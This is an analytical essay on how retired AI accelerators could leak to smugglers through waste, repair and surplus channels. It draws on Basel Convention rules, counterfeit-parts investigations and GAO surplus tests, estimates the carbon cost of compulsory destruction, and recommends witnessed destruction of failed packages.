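The Convention covers waste, and a working module that someone has bought for reuse is not waste. Under its technical guidelines, an exporter can show this with a sales contract or invoice, test results, a declaration that the goods are not waste, and proper packaging. Broken equipment on its way to a repairer is harder to classify. Under the guidelines, a country may treat it as used goods if certain conditions are met, including a contract with the repair facility, but some countries treat it as waste anyway. The same faulty H100 could therefore need only commercial papers on one route but the consent of several governments on another.

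| Shipment | Usual papers | What they reveal about individual chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tested modules for resale | Invoice, test results and declaration | Often a serial number |
| Faulty modules for repair | Contract with the repairer, or waste consent in stricter countries | A serial number if the repairer records one |
| Scrap modules | Notification, written consents and a movement document | Type and weight of the waste |

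The strictest procedure thus gives the least information about individual chips, but a chip registry could copy one of its requirements. The facility that receives the waste must confirm its arrival to the exporter and the exporting country's authorities, and later confirm that disposal is complete. Someone other than the exporter then attests to the destruction, although a dishonest facility could still lie.

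Basel rules and export controls also give exporters opposite reasons to lie. Someone getting rid of broken boards may call them working equipment to avoid the waste procedure, while someone smuggling working accelerators may call them scrap. Environmental inspectors and export control officers who check only their own paperwork could each miss the other's problem. If they shared serial numbers, they could notice a module that one company had reported as scrap and another was exporting as tested equipment.

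### Counterfeit parts from scrapped boards

Scrapped parts can also return to use falsely labeled. In a 2012 report on counterfeit electronic parts in military equipment, the US Senate Armed Services Committee identified about 1,800 suspected cases from 2009 and 2010, involving more than a million parts. The committee traced over 100 of these cases back through the supply chain, and more than 70% led to China. Workers there removed chips from discarded circuit boards and re-marked them to look new or like a better model. Suspect parts reached several American military aircraft, usually after passing through a series of dealers.

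The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the same market by ordering 16 military-grade parts through online trading platforms. None of the parts it received was legitimate.

Congress responded to the committee's early findings with a law, signed in December 2011, that made defence contractors responsible for detecting counterfeits and generally stopped them from charging the government for replacements. It also required them to buy from original manufacturers or authorised dealers where possible. Later regulations required contractors to trace certain parts back to their maker. Neither the law nor the regulations did much to address the trade in scrap boards.

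Much of the demand came from equipment that needed chips nobody made any longer. Military contractors turned to independent dealers for them. Buyers who can't legally get new accelerators are in a similar position, and they have less reason than a defence contractor to refuse parts of doubtful origin.

Accelerators are in one way easier to protect than the military's older chips, which had only printed markings to identify them, because an H100 can sign a challenge with its own key. A counterfeiter would struggle to pass off a slower chip as an H100 to a buyer who tested it. The greater risk is that someone moves the label from a scrapped module to a smuggled one, which would then match a genuine entry in a registry of serial numbers. The committee studied reported cases rather than a random sample of parts, so its findings can't be used to estimate how often this might happen.

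### Undercover tests of military surplus

The US Defense Department has sold surplus equipment to the public for decades. A code on each item's record specifies whether the department can sell it intact or must first destroy its military features. A similar code for accelerators could show a disposal company which modules it may resell.

GAO investigators found that the codes did not always keep sensitive items off the market. They reported in 2006 that they had bought body armour inserts and microcircuits for the F-14 fighter at public sales. They also posed as employees of a defence contractor at two surplus warehouses, where nobody challenged their identity, and left with about $1.1 million of equipment, including mounts for shoulder-fired missiles and circuit cards for naval computers. In 2008 Congress banned the sale of F-14 parts because Iran was the only country still flying the aircraft.

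In another test, reported in 2017, GAO investigators invented a federal law enforcement agency, applied to a programme that gives surplus equipment to police, and obtained more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles. The Defense Department then agreed to verify applicants more carefully and to check the identity of people collecting equipment.

The 2006 test mostly exposed mistakes in sorting and warehouse security, while the 2017 test exposed a failure to check who the customer was. Fixing the sorting and security would not have caught a fictitious agency with approved paperwork. An accelerator could similarly leak if a disposal company resold a module it was supposed to shred, or if the company followed the rules but sold to a buyer using a false identity. GAO chose its targets and tried hard to get past the controls, so its results show that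 leaks were possible but do not measure how common they were.

The military still depends on private firms to dispose of its equipment. One of the ten brokers in the Basel Action Network investigation had recently won a Defense Logistics Agency contract to process sensitive electronic waste from the Defense Department. The group does not report that any military equipment handled under the contract was diverted.

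### Compulsory destruction or reuse

Requiring owners to destroy retired accelerators would be the simplest way to keep them from the wrong buyers. A shredded die cannot be resold or repaired, so nobody would need to vet later buyers. This would help a government that fears secret training runs on old hardware. It would have prevented little of the smuggling that prosecutors have found so far, because most of those goods were probably new, but it could matter more when much larger fleets retire.

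The carbon cost is smaller than one might expect. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimate the emissions from making a card by adding those for its die, its memory and everything else. An 80 GB H100 has a die of about 8.14 square centimetres, so their formula gives:

die: 8.14 × 1.97 ≈ 16 kg of CO₂ equivalent

memory: 80 ÷ 1.876 × 3.45 ≈ 147 kg

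rest of the card: 33 kg

total: about 196 kg

This estimate is probably too low, because the figure for the die comes from an older and simpler manufacturing process. But even double the amount would be small compared with the emissions from running the chip. An H100 rated at 700 watts uses about 34 kilowatt-hours a day if the data centre's other equipment doubles its consumption. On a grid that relies heavily on fossil fuels, with an illustrative 0.4 kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, running the chip for 15 days would emit as much as manufacturing it did. Replacing it with a much more efficient chip could therefore reduce total emissions. On a very clean grid, at 0.02 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, it would take almost ten months to emit as much, so the case for keeping the old chip is stronger.

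Recycling an AI chip recovers little of what went into making it. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) estimates that the value of scrap metal can offset at most 4% of manufacturing emissions, or about 8 kilograms for the H100. Recyclers also recover bulk metals much more readily than scarce ones, which often require unprofitable manual work, according to *Expert Assessment*.

Under the formula used by Morand and colleagues, the die and memory account for over 80% of the card's carbon footprint but less than 1% of its metal depletion, which weights each metal by its scarcity. Nearly all the metal depletion comes from the circuit board, heat sink and other parts. A rule requiring owners to destroy only the package holding the die and memory might therefore reduce the loss, since it would remove the computing power and leave the rest of the board for salvage. It would still waste a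 working chip, but the repair trade would keep a supply of components.

Poorer buyers would lose the most from compulsory destruction. A university department with $8,000 can buy a refurbished A100 but not a new H100. Renting would help only some of these buyers. Richer companies would lose some resale income but would continue to buy new hardware.

Enforcement may be the most serious difficulty. A chip that its owner must destroy is worth a few dollars as scrap and perhaps $20,000 to a smuggler, and a ban on resale would raise the price of the remaining used chips further. The disposal company would have a strong incentive to falsely certify that it had destroyed the chip, and no honest buyer would be waiting for the chip and notice its absence. If nobody witnesses the destruction, requiring it could therefore increase the number of chips that disappear.

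The better policy is to let owners resell working accelerators to registered buyers and to require witnessed destruction of packages that nobody can repair. Such packages have little value to honest buyers, but they make false write-offs easy. In a fleet of 10,000 GPUs, 45 to 500 might fail each year. One witness working at the pace of the inspectors in the New Jersey case, about 30 items a day, would need two to 17 days a year for those failures, compared with 333 days if the owner had to destroy the whole fleet.
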